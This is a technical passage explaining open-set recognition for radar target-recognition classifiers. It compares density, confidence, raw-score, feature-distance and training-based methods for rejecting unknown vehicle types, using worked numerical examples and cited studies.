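Even if library and unknown types are clearly separated, the system has to estimate the library's density, which is hard for whole images. A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training images, and some kinds can compute a density for any image. Rejecting images whose density falls below a threshold looks like distance rejection without the need for a bell-shaped distribution or hand-picked features.

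Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that rejecting inputs with low estimated density can fail badly. They trained density models on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the models assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the training photographs. A low-density threshold would have accepted nearly all the house numbers.

One explanation is that, in data with many features, real samples hardly ever fall in the regions of highest density. If an input has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its squared distance from the mean is about 100, give or take 14. An input with every feature exactly at 0 has the highest density, about e^50 times that of an ordinary input, yet the distribution would practically never produce anything close to it. On this account, unfamiliar images sit in these high-density regions, and a system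 should also reject inputs whose density is unusually high.

Zhang and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Fang and colleagues (2024), reject this explanation as implausible for the images that matter. They argue that small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure, even when the familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. For example, suppose the library images are spread evenly over a region of volume 1, so their true density is 1. A model puts 99 percent of its probability there and the other 1 percent in a separate region of volume 0.001. Its density is 0.99 on library images and 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 in the other region. The average log density of library images, which training usually maximises, is only 0.01 below its best possible value. The model would therefore look almost perfect in tests on library images, although it gives anything in the second region about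 ten times the density of a real library vehicle.

Density also depends on the scale used for each feature. If the library's density is 0.10 per metre at a length of 5 metres and 0.06 at 10 metres, the shorter vehicle looks more familiar. If the developer uses the logarithm of length instead, each density is multiplied by the length, giving 0.5 and 0.6, and the order reverses. The likelihood ratio is unaffected, because the same factor multiplies its numerator and denominator.

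Ren and colleagues (2019) also used a density ratio, because they found that background pixels could dominate an image's density. They divided that density by the density from a second model, trained on deliberately corrupted images to capture mostly background. This correction may matter for radar images like those in MSTAR, where the ground around a vehicle fills much of the picture. But the ratio uses the second model's density in place of the unknown types' density, and it works only as well as that substitute.

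### A new type, or a known type in new conditions

Even a perfect estimate of the library's density would not separate a new type from a known type seen in new conditions. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the correct label for given features stays the same, as when a classifier trained on ordinary pictures of dogs is shown a dog in a raincoat. In semantic shift, the relation between features and label changes, as when a classifier that knows only cats and dogs is shown a fox. For a radar, covariate shift could come from a steeper viewing angle, wet ground or trees, and semantic shift from a vehicle type outside the library.

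A distance test can reject a partly hidden known type as well as an unknown one. Suppose trees hide the last 0.8 metres of a real T-72, leaving a visible patch of 6.2 by 3.6 metres. The length is four standard deviations too short and the width is exactly average, so d² = 16 / 0.75 = 21.3. The bulldozer scored 17.3, so any threshold high enough to accept the partly hidden T-72 will also accept the bulldozer. Such a threshold would also raise the open space risk from zero to about 70 percent, because the acceptance ellipse would grow from 0.5 to 1.7 square metres.

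Tamang and colleagues note that semantic shift can also occur with no change in the features. A good decoy comes close to this case.

Refusing the hidden T-72 may be the safer choice if the classifier has never learned to handle partly hidden vehicles. But an operator would be wrong to conclude from the refusal that the vehicle is a new type. Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should both label known types correctly in new conditions and reject new types.

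Developers can reduce the conflict when they know which conditions will change. The angle at which an aircraft's radar views the ground is known, so the system can compare each image with reference images from a similar angle, and a change of angle no longer adds to the distance. Weather and terrain are harder to match. Developers can add training images with wet ground or partial cover, but these widen the region that the system accepts as a T-72, and some unknown types may fall inside it. If cover changes the same measurements that distinguish a bulldozer from a tank, for example, the added images will make the bulldozer harder to reject.

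## Why a threshold on confidence misses unknown types

An example with a single measurement shows that a threshold on the confidence score can be ideal for ambiguity rejection but useless for novelty rejection in the same system.

### An example with one measurement

Suppose a system measures one feature x of each vehicle, on a scale where BMP-2s average −1 and T-72s average 1. Both types follow bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, written N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), and they are equally common. Bayes' rule gives

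P(T-72 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The confidence score is this probability when x is positive, and the probability of a BMP-2 when x is negative. It is 0.5 at x = 0 and reaches 0.9 at about x = ±1.1. A threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects everything between −1.1 and 1.1 and labels everything else. Because the two types overlap heavily, this rejects 52 percent of library vehicles, but the error rate among labelled vehicles falls from 16 percent to about 4 percent. The posteriors are exact, so this is Chow's rule working as intended.

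Suppose an unknown object arrives with x = 10. The formula gives a probability above 0.99999999 that it is a T-72, so the system labels it a T-72. But the library density at that point is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The measurement is nine standard deviations from the T-72 average and eleven from the BMP-2 average, so a library vehicle would almost never produce it.

A threshold on the density would handle this object correctly. If the developer sets it to refuse the 5 percent of library vehicles with the lowest density, the cut-off is about 0.052, and the system refuses everything beyond 2.65 on either side.

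| x | Confidence score | Library density | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | Density threshold of 0.052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | declines | labels |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | labels | labels |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | labels | declines |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | labels | declines |

The two thresholds give opposite results at 0 and at 10, as Chow's rule and the distance test did for the midway vehicle and the bulldozer in the previous section.

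Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because confidence rises steadily with distance from 0. Any threshold high enough to reject the object at 10 would also reject everything between −10 and 10, which includes practically every library vehicle.

### What softmax leaves out

Softmax compares library types only with each other. Suppose that 9 percent of the vehicles that produce a certain image are T-72s, 1 percent are BMP-2s and 90 percent are D7 bulldozers. A classifier trained without bulldozers learns only the ratio of T-72s to BMP-2s. It gives the T-72 a probability of 0.09 / 0.10, or 0.9, although nine out of ten such images show a bulldozer.

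The classifier in effect divides each type's true probability by the chance that the object is in the library at all. Narasimhan and colleagues show that, when one type is missing from training, the ideal rule for rejecting it is to decline when that chance falls below a certain level. A threshold on confidence cannot apply this rule, because the confidence score does not determine that chance. If T-72s and BMP-2s are equally likely and bulldozers are missing from the library, the classifier outputs 0.5 for each of the two known types whether the chance of a bulldozer is 1 percent or 99 percent. Narasimhan and colleagues use a similar case to prove that in some situations no threshold on the confidence score works.

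In the one-dimensional example, the log odds of a T-72 against a BMP-2 are 2x, so each further step of 1 away from the library multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The classifier therefore becomes more confident as the object becomes less like anything in the library.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing factor s, the image eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each raw score changes linearly with s.

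If those lines are 0.8s + 1 for the T-72 and 0.3s + 2 for the BMP-2, the gap between them is 0.5s − 1. The T-72's confidence is then 0.98 at s = 10 and 0.9999 at s = 20. Confidence approaches 1 as s grows unless the top lines have exactly the same slope. Hein and colleagues therefore conclude that such networks almost always give high confidence far from the training data.

This result is weaker for real images, because pixel values have a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that with bounded inputs, the confidence cannot become arbitrarily high. An image of a bulldozer also wouldn't look like a T-72 image with its brightness multiplied by twenty. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of the network makes confidence fall with distance, but it doesn't predict the score of any particular unknown vehicle.

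Hein and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, they search near inputs from outside the library for the point where the network is most confident, and train it to be less confident there. This lowered confidence far from the training data, while the error rate and confidence on the original task stayed similar to those with ordinary training. The result still depends on where the developer chooses to search.

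Another option is to threshold the largest raw score, before softmax compares the types. Narasimhan and colleagues warn that this can also fail, as the one-dimensional example shows. One network might compute raw scores of x for the T-72 and −x for the BMP-2, while another might compute −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2. The difference between the two scores is 2x in both networks, so they give the same labels and the same confidence. But at x = 10 the largest raw score is 10 in the first network, higher than for almost any library vehicle, and −40.5 in the second, far lower than for almost any library vehicle. A threshold on the largest raw score would therefore accept the object in the first network and reject it in the second. Ordinary training depends only on the softmax outputs, so it does not favor either network.

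### Selective classifiers tested on random pixels

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods and found no clear winner at avoiding errors on familiar data. They also tested an extreme case of novelty by giving images of uniformly random pixel values to the 16 methods that can handle more than two classes, across 20 image collections. An ideal system would reject every such image.

No method rejected all the random images in every collection. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, most methods rejected nearly all of them once the declaration rate on ordinary images was 90 percent or lower. On a collection of microscope images of tissue, most methods labelled nearly all of them at every setting, and only two methods rejected them all.

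The best method on average for rejecting random images trained several networks and computed the entropy of their outputs. With its threshold set to label 70 percent of ordinary images, it still labelled about 15 percent of the random ones, and with the threshold set at 99 percent, it labelled 46 percent. Using the networks' average softmax output instead gave 22 and 70 percent. Yet the average softmax output ranked first for avoiding errors on ordinary images, where the entropy score was significantly worse than the top methods in at least one comparison. The best scores for ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection were therefore different, even when they came from similarly trained sets of networks.

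Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that developers did not necessarily design these methods for unfamiliar inputs. Random pixels are also an unrealistic test, since no radar image of a vehicle would look like them. But they are about as unlike the images in any target library as possible, so if a method labels them instead of rejecting them, there is little reason to trust it to reject a bulldozer.

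### One threshold on a combined score

A system with a better score can avoid both failures in the one-dimensional example. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the best score from the loss assigned to each outcome. The derivation also shows where the combined rule in the previous section comes from.

Keep the costs from Chow's rule, 1 for a wrong label on a library vehicle and c for refusing one, and let labelling an unknown object cost m and refusing it cost nothing. Let π be the share of unknown objects among all inputs, and e(x) the conditional error, which is the 1 − p of Chow's rule. At features x, the expected cost of giving a label is proportional to

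(1 − π) × f_library(x) × e(x) + π × f_unknown(x) × m

and the expected cost of refusing is proportional to

(1 − π) × f_library(x) × c

Dividing both by (1 − π) × f_library(x) gives the rule. The system should label the object when

e(x) + m × π / (1 − π) × f_unknown(x) / f_library(x) < c

The left side is a single score, and c is a single threshold. If there are no unknown objects, π is zero and the rule becomes Chow's.

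To apply the rule to the one-dimensional example, let c be 0.1 and m be 1, and suppose one object in five is of an unknown type, so π / (1 − π) is 0.25. Suppose also that unknown objects are spread evenly between −20 and 20, so their density there is 0.025.

| x | Conditional error | Weighted density ratio | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.526 | declines |
| 1.2 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.112 | declines |
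| 2 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.069 | labels |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | about 10¹⁶ | about 10¹⁶ | declines |

The system now labels an object only if it lies between about 1.3 and 2.5 from zero, on either side. It declines to label objects at 0 because the conditional error there is high, and at 10 because the density ratio there is very large.

At 1.2, neither part of the score exceeds 0.1, so a system with two separate tests, each with a threshold of 0.1, would label the object. The combined rule declines because the risks of a wrong label and of an unknown type together cost more than a refusal. A designer therefore needs only one threshold to decide whether to label, provided that it applies to the combined score. (Operators may still want to know which risk caused the refusal, which a later section discusses.)

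Franc and colleagues also consider a user who cannot supply the costs or π and sets limits instead. For example, the system might have to label at least 70 percent of library vehicles and at most 20 percent of unknown objects, with as few errors as possible on the library vehicles it labels. They prove that the best rule still compares the conditional error plus a weighted density ratio with a threshold. The weight and threshold now have to be tuned, and their best values no longer depend on π. But tuning them to meet the limit on unknown objects requires examples of unknown objects.

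Franc and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which three library types have averages of −1, 1 and 3, and the unknown objects cluster tightly around 3, much as good decoys of the third type would. With the limits of 70 and 20 percent, a threshold on the conditional error alone could not meet the requirements at any setting, because the unknown objects lie where the classifier is confident. A threshold on the density ratio alone met them, with errors on 15.7 percent of the labelled library objects. The combined score with a tuned weight reduced this to 13.3 percent. The gain is modest, and the simulation gave every method the exact densities, which no developer has.

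The same simulation shows that choosing a method by AUROC or OSCR, two common measures, can lead to a bad choice. The density ratio alone had the highest AUROC, 0.88, because it separates unknown objects from library objects as well as possible, but it also had the highest error rate of the methods that met the requirements. The conditional error alone ranked first on OSCR, which combines correct classification of the accepted library inputs with the false known acceptance rate, but it could not meet the requirements.

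### Tests of combined scores on photographs

With real images, developers have to replace the density ratio with a substitute computed from the network. Machine-learning researchers have proposed many scores for detecting "out-of-distribution" inputs, which come from outside the training distribution. Xia and Bouganis (2022) showed in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that a score can get better at detecting these inputs while making the system worse overall.

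One study compared the largest softmax output with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each raw score. The library contained 200 classes of photographs, and the unknown images were nature photographs from another collection. The energy score separated unknown images from library images better than softmax did. But the improvement came from library images that the network misclassified, which looked more familiar under the energy score than under softmax. The energy score was no better at separating unknown images from correctly classified library images, and it was worse at separating misclassified library images from correctly classified ones.

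A system that declines both wrong labels and unknown types gains nothing from rating a misclassified T-72 as familiar, since it should withhold the label anyway. Xia and Bouganis argue that softmax should be the best guide to errors on library images, because training fits it to the probabilities of the library types, and their experiments support this. Their own method, SIRC, keeps softmax as the main score and uses a second score, such as the total strength of the features inside the network, to correct it. If p is the largest softmax output and z is the number of standard deviations by which the second score lies below its library average, the uncertainty is

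(1 − p) × (1 + e^(z − 3))

For an image with ordinary feature strength, z is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so the softmax confidence effectively determines the uncertainty. If z is 6, the factor is 21, and an image with a confidence of 0.99 has the same uncertainty as an ordinary image with a confidence of 0.80.

Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax alone across many sets of unknown images and several network designs, while existing detectors did not. They also found that the ranking of methods changed with the share of unknown images, their source, and the relative weight given to the two kinds of mistake. A developer therefore cannot assume the best method on one test will be the best in the field.

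Narasimhan and colleagues object that SIRC multiplies the two scores, whereas the ideal rule adds them. For the object at x = 10, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Even if its second score were ten standard deviations below average, the second factor would be only about 1,100, so the uncertainty would be about two in a million and SIRC would label the object. Under the additive rule, a large density ratio leads to a refusal however confident the classifier is.

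The paper's additive method adds the two scores as the ideal rule does, using a substitute for the density ratio. The paper compares methods by the area under a risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The curve counts both wrong labels and accepted unknown images, with an accepted unknown image weighted three times as heavily as a wrong label. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the library and house numbers as the unknown images, softmax alone scored 0.318, the better version of SIRC 0.270 and the better version of the additive method 0.204.

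The additive method did less well with the larger ImageNet collection as the library. When it used feature strength as the second score, it did worse than softmax alone on all eight sets of unknown images. With a second score that measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions in which library images vary, it did better than softmax on five sets and worse on three. A combined score can thus be worse than softmax alone if the substitute for the density ratio is poor, and a developer without examples of the unknown types has no sure way to find out beforehand.

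Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a version on the kind of "wild" mixture described in the previous section, and whether this helped depended on where the mixture's unknown photographs came from. When they came from the same collection as those in the test, this version had the best result in five of seven comparisons. When they came from a different collection, versions trained on the library alone were best in seven of ten.

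Franc and colleagues tested the simpler step of adding a second score to softmax, and found smaller gains. One such score was based on an image's distance from its nearest training images in the network's features. With CIFAR-10 as the library, CIFAR-100 images as the unknown types and 80 percent of library images labelled, the error rate on those labels was 0.676 percent for softmax, 0.665 percent for the distance score and 0.652 percent for the two together. The AUROC was 0.871 for softmax and 0.896 for both the distance score and the combination, so the combination did at least as well as either score alone on both measures. The paper's claim that the combinations consistently outperformed the other methods on every measure is slightly too strong. When the library was handwritten digits and the unknown types were colour photographs, the largest raw score alone had an AUROC of 0.993, while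 the two combinations had 0.991 and 0.992.

### Would a better classifier be enough?

All of this might matter less if improving the classifier also improved novelty rejection. Vaze, Han and colleagues make the best-known case for this in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). They found that, across network designs and training objectives, a network's accuracy on its library classes correlates strongly with its ability to tell that an image belongs to none of them. They also improved the rejection of unknown classes by using standard advances in training to raise accuracy on the library classes. On this evidence, a developer might do better to improve the classifier than to add a special method for unknown types.

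The one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an unknown type has signatures centred on 0, between the two library types, with a standard deviation of 1. A better network learns a feature that moves the centres of the library types from −1 and 1 to −3 and 3 but leaves the unknown type at 0. Accuracy on the library types rises from 84 percent to 99.9 percent. The AUROC of the confidence score for telling library vehicles from unknown ones rises from 64 percent to 97 percent. With the threshold set to label 95 percent of library vehicles, the false known acceptance rate falls from 92 percent to 18 percent.

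If the unknown type is centred on 10 instead, the system labels practically every unknown object both before and after the same improvement. The correlation therefore depends on where unknown types fall in the network's features. In practice, unfamiliar images may often fall in between. Xia and Bouganis chose feature strength as a second score because it tends to be lower for unknown images, and weak features generally lead to small raw scores and low confidence. Trained networks tend to behave this way, but it is not guaranteed. Vaze and colleagues found that results varied far more with which classes they left out than with how many, which matters for near-known unknowns, covered two sections below.

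Later work supports the argument only in part. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) trained nine kinds of classifier on images in some styles, such as photographs and sketches, and tested them on a new style, such as cartoons. They added images of unknown classes, up to a quarter of the test set, and measured how much accuracy improved when the system refused the images with the worst scores. Scores based on the network's features improved accuracy more than softmax or the largest raw score did. This advantage grew with the share of unknown classes, significantly for one of the feature scores. The choice of classifier had no significant effect.

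The result from Müller and colleagues counts against the idea that a good classifier makes the choice of rejection score unimportant. So does the CIFAR-10 comparison by Franc and colleagues, in which the distance score reached a higher AUROC than softmax. But Müller and colleagues did not directly test what Vaze and colleagues claim. They measured the gain from refusing images, and a more accurate classifier has less to gain. Most of their classifiers also differed in the training method used to cope with new styles, and none of these methods was consistently more accurate than ordinary training.

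Feature scores can also fail. In the digits test, a score that combines features with raw scores had an AUROC of 0.860 against colour photographs, while softmax reached 0.989. The reasonable approach is to train the most accurate classifier available, because this often improves both kinds of rejection, and then check whether adding a novelty score helps on the unknown types that matter most. High accuracy on the library cannot replace that check, since the classifier in the one-dimensional example was the best possible and still labelled the object at 10 a T-72.

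## Open-set recognition methods, step by step

A classifier can be as accurate as its data allow and still confidently label an object far outside its library, so rejecting such objects requires a sign of novelty other than the classifier's confidence. Developers have looked for one in the pattern of the raw scores, in their overall level and in the features behind them, and have changed the training to make the sign clearer. Every method assumes something about where unknown types will fall among the scores or features, and fails on types that fall elsewhere.

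### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, a function that replaces softmax. According to *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022), it was the first method to adapt a deep network to open-set recognition. OpenMax works on an already trained network and uses all the raw scores for an image, because each class has a typical pattern of scores. A photograph of a great white shark, for example, produces high raw scores for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs. An image from outside the library may produce a high score for the great white shark without the usual scores for other sharks and whales.

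The developer prepares OpenMax once, using the training images:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. For each type, average their lists of raw scores. The result is the type's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the mean of its type.
3. Take the largest distances for each type (Bendale and Boult used 20) and fit a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that statisticians use to describe extreme values.

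The fitted curve gives the probability that an image at distance d lies too far out to belong to the type:

F(d) = 1 − e^(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ)

Here τ, λ and κ come from the fit, and F is 0 when d is below τ.

For a new image, OpenMax ranks the types by raw score and revises the top α of them, where the developer chooses α. The type at rank i loses this share of its raw score:

(α − i) / α × F(d)

The method adds what it removed from the types' scores to a new score for "unknown", so the total stays the same. Softmax then converts the revised scores and the new one into probabilities. The system declines to name a type if "unknown" has the largest probability or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

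In an invented example, the library holds the T-72, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, a wheeled troop carrier. T-72 images have mean raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 for the three types, and the fit for the T-72 gives τ = 1.5, λ = 1 and κ = 2. A bulldozer produces raw scores of 8, 1 and 3. Ordinary softmax gives the bulldozer a 0.99 probability of being a T-72, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept that label. The bulldozer's distance from the T-72 mean is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, so F is 1 − e^(−1.5²), or 0.89. The bulldozer is so far from the other two means that F is 1 for both, and α is 3.

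| Type | Raw score | Rank | F(d) | Share lost | Revised score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 3.23 | 0.07 |
| BTR-70 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| BMP-2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Unknown | | | | | 5.77 | 0.90 |

OpenMax rejects the bulldozer. A real T-72 with raw scores of 9, 2 and 1 is only 1 from the mean, so it keeps its full score and its label. But a closely related tank from outside the library might score 9, 2 and 2. Its distance of 1.41 is still below τ, so OpenMax calls it a T-72 with a probability above 0.99. Bendale and Boult concede that OpenMax will probably not reject unknown classes that differ from a library class only in fine detail.

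Because F rises with distance, Bendale and Boult could prove that OpenMax, unlike a threshold on softmax, limits open space risk. The proof uses distance between lists of raw scores, so OpenMax cannot distinguish two objects that look nothing alike but produce the same raw scores.

The rank weights can limit rejection in a small library. Bendale and Boult had 1,000 classes and set α to 10, so the top class could lose up to 90 percent of its score. With two types and α set to 2, the top type can lose at most half, and "unknown" can never score higher than it. Rejection would then depend entirely on the threshold on the largest probability.

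Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the library classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognize but the network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3 percent of the total. It did especially well on the fooling images, which made up half of the unknown inputs, so the overall gain probably overstates the benefit for ordinary unfamiliar objects. They also recommend tuning the settings on a sample of unknown images, so even this method works best with some examples of what it should reject.

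Lyu and colleagues later simplified the method with MetaMax, which fits the Weibull curves directly to the raw scores, without using means or distances. They report that it beats OpenMax and roughly matches other leading methods of the time.

### Raw scores and what softmax discards

A simpler option is to decline when the largest raw score is too low. Machine-learning papers call raw scores "logits" and this method "maximum logit". The energy score from the previous section, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is ln(e^a + e^b) for two types with raw scores a and b. The confidence score is tied to both by a simple equation:

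ln(confidence) = largest raw score − energy score

Softmax therefore keeps the difference between the two quantities and discards their level.

| Object | Raw scores (T-72, BMP-2) | Confidence | Largest raw score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear T-72 | 5, 2 | 0.95 | 5 | 5.05 |
| Poor BMP-2 image | 2.1, 2.4 | 0.57 | 2.4 | 2.95 |
| Tractor | 1, −2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

The clear T-72 and the tractor have the same confidence, but their other two scores are far apart. A threshold of 2 on either of those scores would accept both military vehicles and reject the tractor. The poor BMP-2 image would still need a separate check for ambiguity.

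These scores rely on an unknown type producing low raw scores for every library type, but, as the previous section noted, softmax training does not determine the level of the raw scores. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) explains that the level is set in practice because networks start with small weights and a standard penalty called weight decay keeps pulling them towards zero. As a result, the weights that connect any one feature to the various classes add up to almost exactly zero.

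Of the two networks compared earlier, ordinary training favours the one with raw scores of x and −x over the one with −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2. The second network's scores share the term −x²/2, which makes both fall as the object gets further from the library. That term cancels in softmax, so it doesn't reduce the training loss, and weight decay removes it. The first network gives the object at x = 10 a very high raw score. Raw scores can reject unknown types that produce weak features, but an unknown type that strongly produces the features of a T-72 will pass.

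The choice between the two scores seems to matter little. Dietterich and Guyer tested a method that drops 90 percent of the final weights and then uses the sum inside the energy score. It did slightly worse than the largest raw score on four of five sets of unknown photographs and about the same on the fifth.

### Distances between features

The network computes the raw scores from the features in the layer before them, often several hundred numbers per image. A developer can apply the Mahalanobis distance from the earlier example to these features instead of to length and width. The usual version, as Dietterich and Guyer describe it, computes a mean for each type and one covariance matrix shared by all types, and rejects an image that is too far from the nearest mean.

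A nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about how each type's features are distributed. It stores the features of every training image and measures the distance from a new image to the closest one. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) uses this distance to choose the label and to reject the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can disagree when a type looks different from different angles. Suppose one feature of a T-72 lies between −4 and −2 in images from the front and between 2 and 4 in images from the side. The mean is 0, where no T-72 falls. An unknown vehicle at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so it looks more typical than any real T-72. But its nearest training image is 2 away, while a new T-72 will almost always have one much closer. The nearest-neighbour method has disadvantages, however,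 because it must keep all the training features and a single mislabelled image makes the system accept whatever lies near that image.

Both methods assume that the features of unknown types lie away from those of the library types. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the library images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

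Distances can also fail when the network does compute a useful feature, because they add up all the other features too. Suppose an image has 500 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown type differs from the library in one of them, by 4 standard deviations. On that feature alone, the AUROC would be above 0.99. Over all 500, a library image has a squared distance of about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32, and the unknown type adds only 16. The AUROC falls to about 0.64. Li and colleagues found this effect in networks trained on ImageNet. When they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given set of unknown images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But they had to use the unknown images to choose the directions, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

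### Changing how the network learns

The methods so far leave the trained network unchanged. A one-versus-all classifier changes the final stage, giving each type its own yes-or-no output. The T-72 output is trained with T-72 images as positive examples and all other library images as negative ones. Each output converts its raw score s into 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The outputs need not add up to one, so the system can decline to name a type when all of them are low. If a tractor produces raw scores of −1 and −3, its outputs are 0.27 and 0.05, whereas softmax would give 0.88 and 0.12.

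This approach assumes that whatever separates a T-72 from the rest of the library also separates it from unknown types. The assumption fails in the one-measurement example, where the only negative examples are BMP-2s, centred on −1. The best possible T-72 output is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), the same formula as before, and the object at 10 again gets a probability of almost 1.

Scheirer and colleagues, who defined open space risk, added a second boundary to exclude such objects. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes their "1-vs-set" machine as enclosing each type between two planes. In the example, the T-72's region might run from 0 to 3, which excludes the object at 10. With many features, though, the space between two parallel planes still extends without limit in every direction along them.

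In prototype methods, the developer gives each type one or more reference points in feature space, called prototypes, and trains the network to place every image close to a prototype of its own type. The system then rejects objects that are far from all the prototypes. Tighter clusters leave more empty space for unknown types to fall into. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, point out that tighter clusters do not help when an unknown type overlaps a library type, because any object inside a dense cluster is close to the prototype, whatever it is. The training may encourage overlap, since it rewards the network for ignoring differences between one tank and the next.

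Chen and colleagues reversed the idea in 2021 with reciprocal points. Each type gets a point that represents everything the type is not, and training pushes the type's images away from it. Suppose, in a simplified case with two features, that T-72 images cluster at (5, 0) and BMP-2 images at (−5, 0), with reciprocal points at (−1, 0) for the T-72 and (1, 0) for the BMP-2. The system chooses the type whose reciprocal point is farther away, so it labels an image at (5, 0) a T-72, because the distances are 6 to the T-72's point and 4 to the BMP-2's. An object that activates few features lands near (0, 0), only about 1 from both points, and the system rejects it.

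Dietterich and Guyer explain that the method works by pulling known classes away from the centre of the feature space, where images of unknown classes tend to collect. That assumption fails if an unknown type produces strong features in an unexpected direction. An object at (0, 9) is 9.1 from both reciprocal points, further than a real T-72 is, so a threshold on the distance would accept it as a known class.

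### Synthetic unknowns

Another approach is to manufacture examples of unknown types. Most of these methods use a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce artificial samples and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Gao and colleagues, who identify drones by their radio signals, follow these steps:

1. Train a classifier on the library drones.
2. Train a generator to produce artificial signals.
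3. Run the artificial signals through the classifier and keep the ones it misclassifies.
4. Label these "unknown" and retrain only the last layer of the classifier on them and the real signals.
5. Fit Weibull curves and revise the scores, as in OpenMax.

Retraining only the last layer protects accuracy on the library types, which earlier open-set methods for drones had reduced. With 25 drone types, Gao and colleagues report 95.1 percent accuracy on known drones and 96.1 percent on unknown ones. However, the retrained layer can use only the features that the network already computes, so training on the artificial signals cannot make it respond to anything those features miss.

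The approach assumes that real unknown types resemble the artificial ones. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier version, G-OpenMax, improved results on monochrome images but helped little with natural photographs. Zhao and colleagues say that most recent work has turned to other methods partly because the artificial types do not resemble real unknowns. Generated data can also fail when it imitates the known types. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) reports that, in simulated drone radar, a classifier trained with such data detected unknown drones with AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.63. Developers can instead train on real images of non-target vehicles, which the section on civilian look-alikes covers.

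### The familiarity hypothesis

Unfamiliar objects may produce low raw scores because networks respond to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. Dietterich and Guyer, at Oregon State University, proposed this explanation, which they call the familiarity hypothesis.

Suppose a network has learned features for a gun barrel, a turret and tracks, and the T-72's raw score weights them by 3, 2 and 1. A T-72 activates each feature at a strength of 1 and scores 6. A bulldozer activates only the tracks feature and scores 1, so the system rejects it. The bulldozer's blade does not affect the score, because no library vehicle has a blade and training never produced a feature for one. A mobile crane whose boom activates the barrel feature and whose cab activates the turret feature scores 5, so the system may well accept it as a T-72.

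Several of Dietterich and Guyer's results support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten features above a strength of 1, while images from the other four activated about six. They also blurred the main object in photographs and recorded which features changed, to find those that respond to the object rather than its background. On 857 photographs of unknown classes, the features that normally respond to library objects and raise their scores accounted for nearly all the variation in how novel each image seemed.

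If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should make it look novel, and blurring the known objects did reduce the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The distance test showed the same weakness with the T-72 behind trees. Training on more classes should also improve novelty detection, because it produces more features that an unknown object can lack. With ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training raised the AUROC of the largest raw score from 0.757 to 0.886. The unknown images still activated fewer features than the known ones, as the hypothesis implies.

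Dietterich and Guyer point out that such a system also fails when a familiar and an unfamiliar object appear in the same image, because the familiar one keeps the score high and the unfamiliar one goes unnoticed. They recommend detecting objects first and scoring each one separately, which target recognition systems already do when they pass individual vehicles to the classifier.
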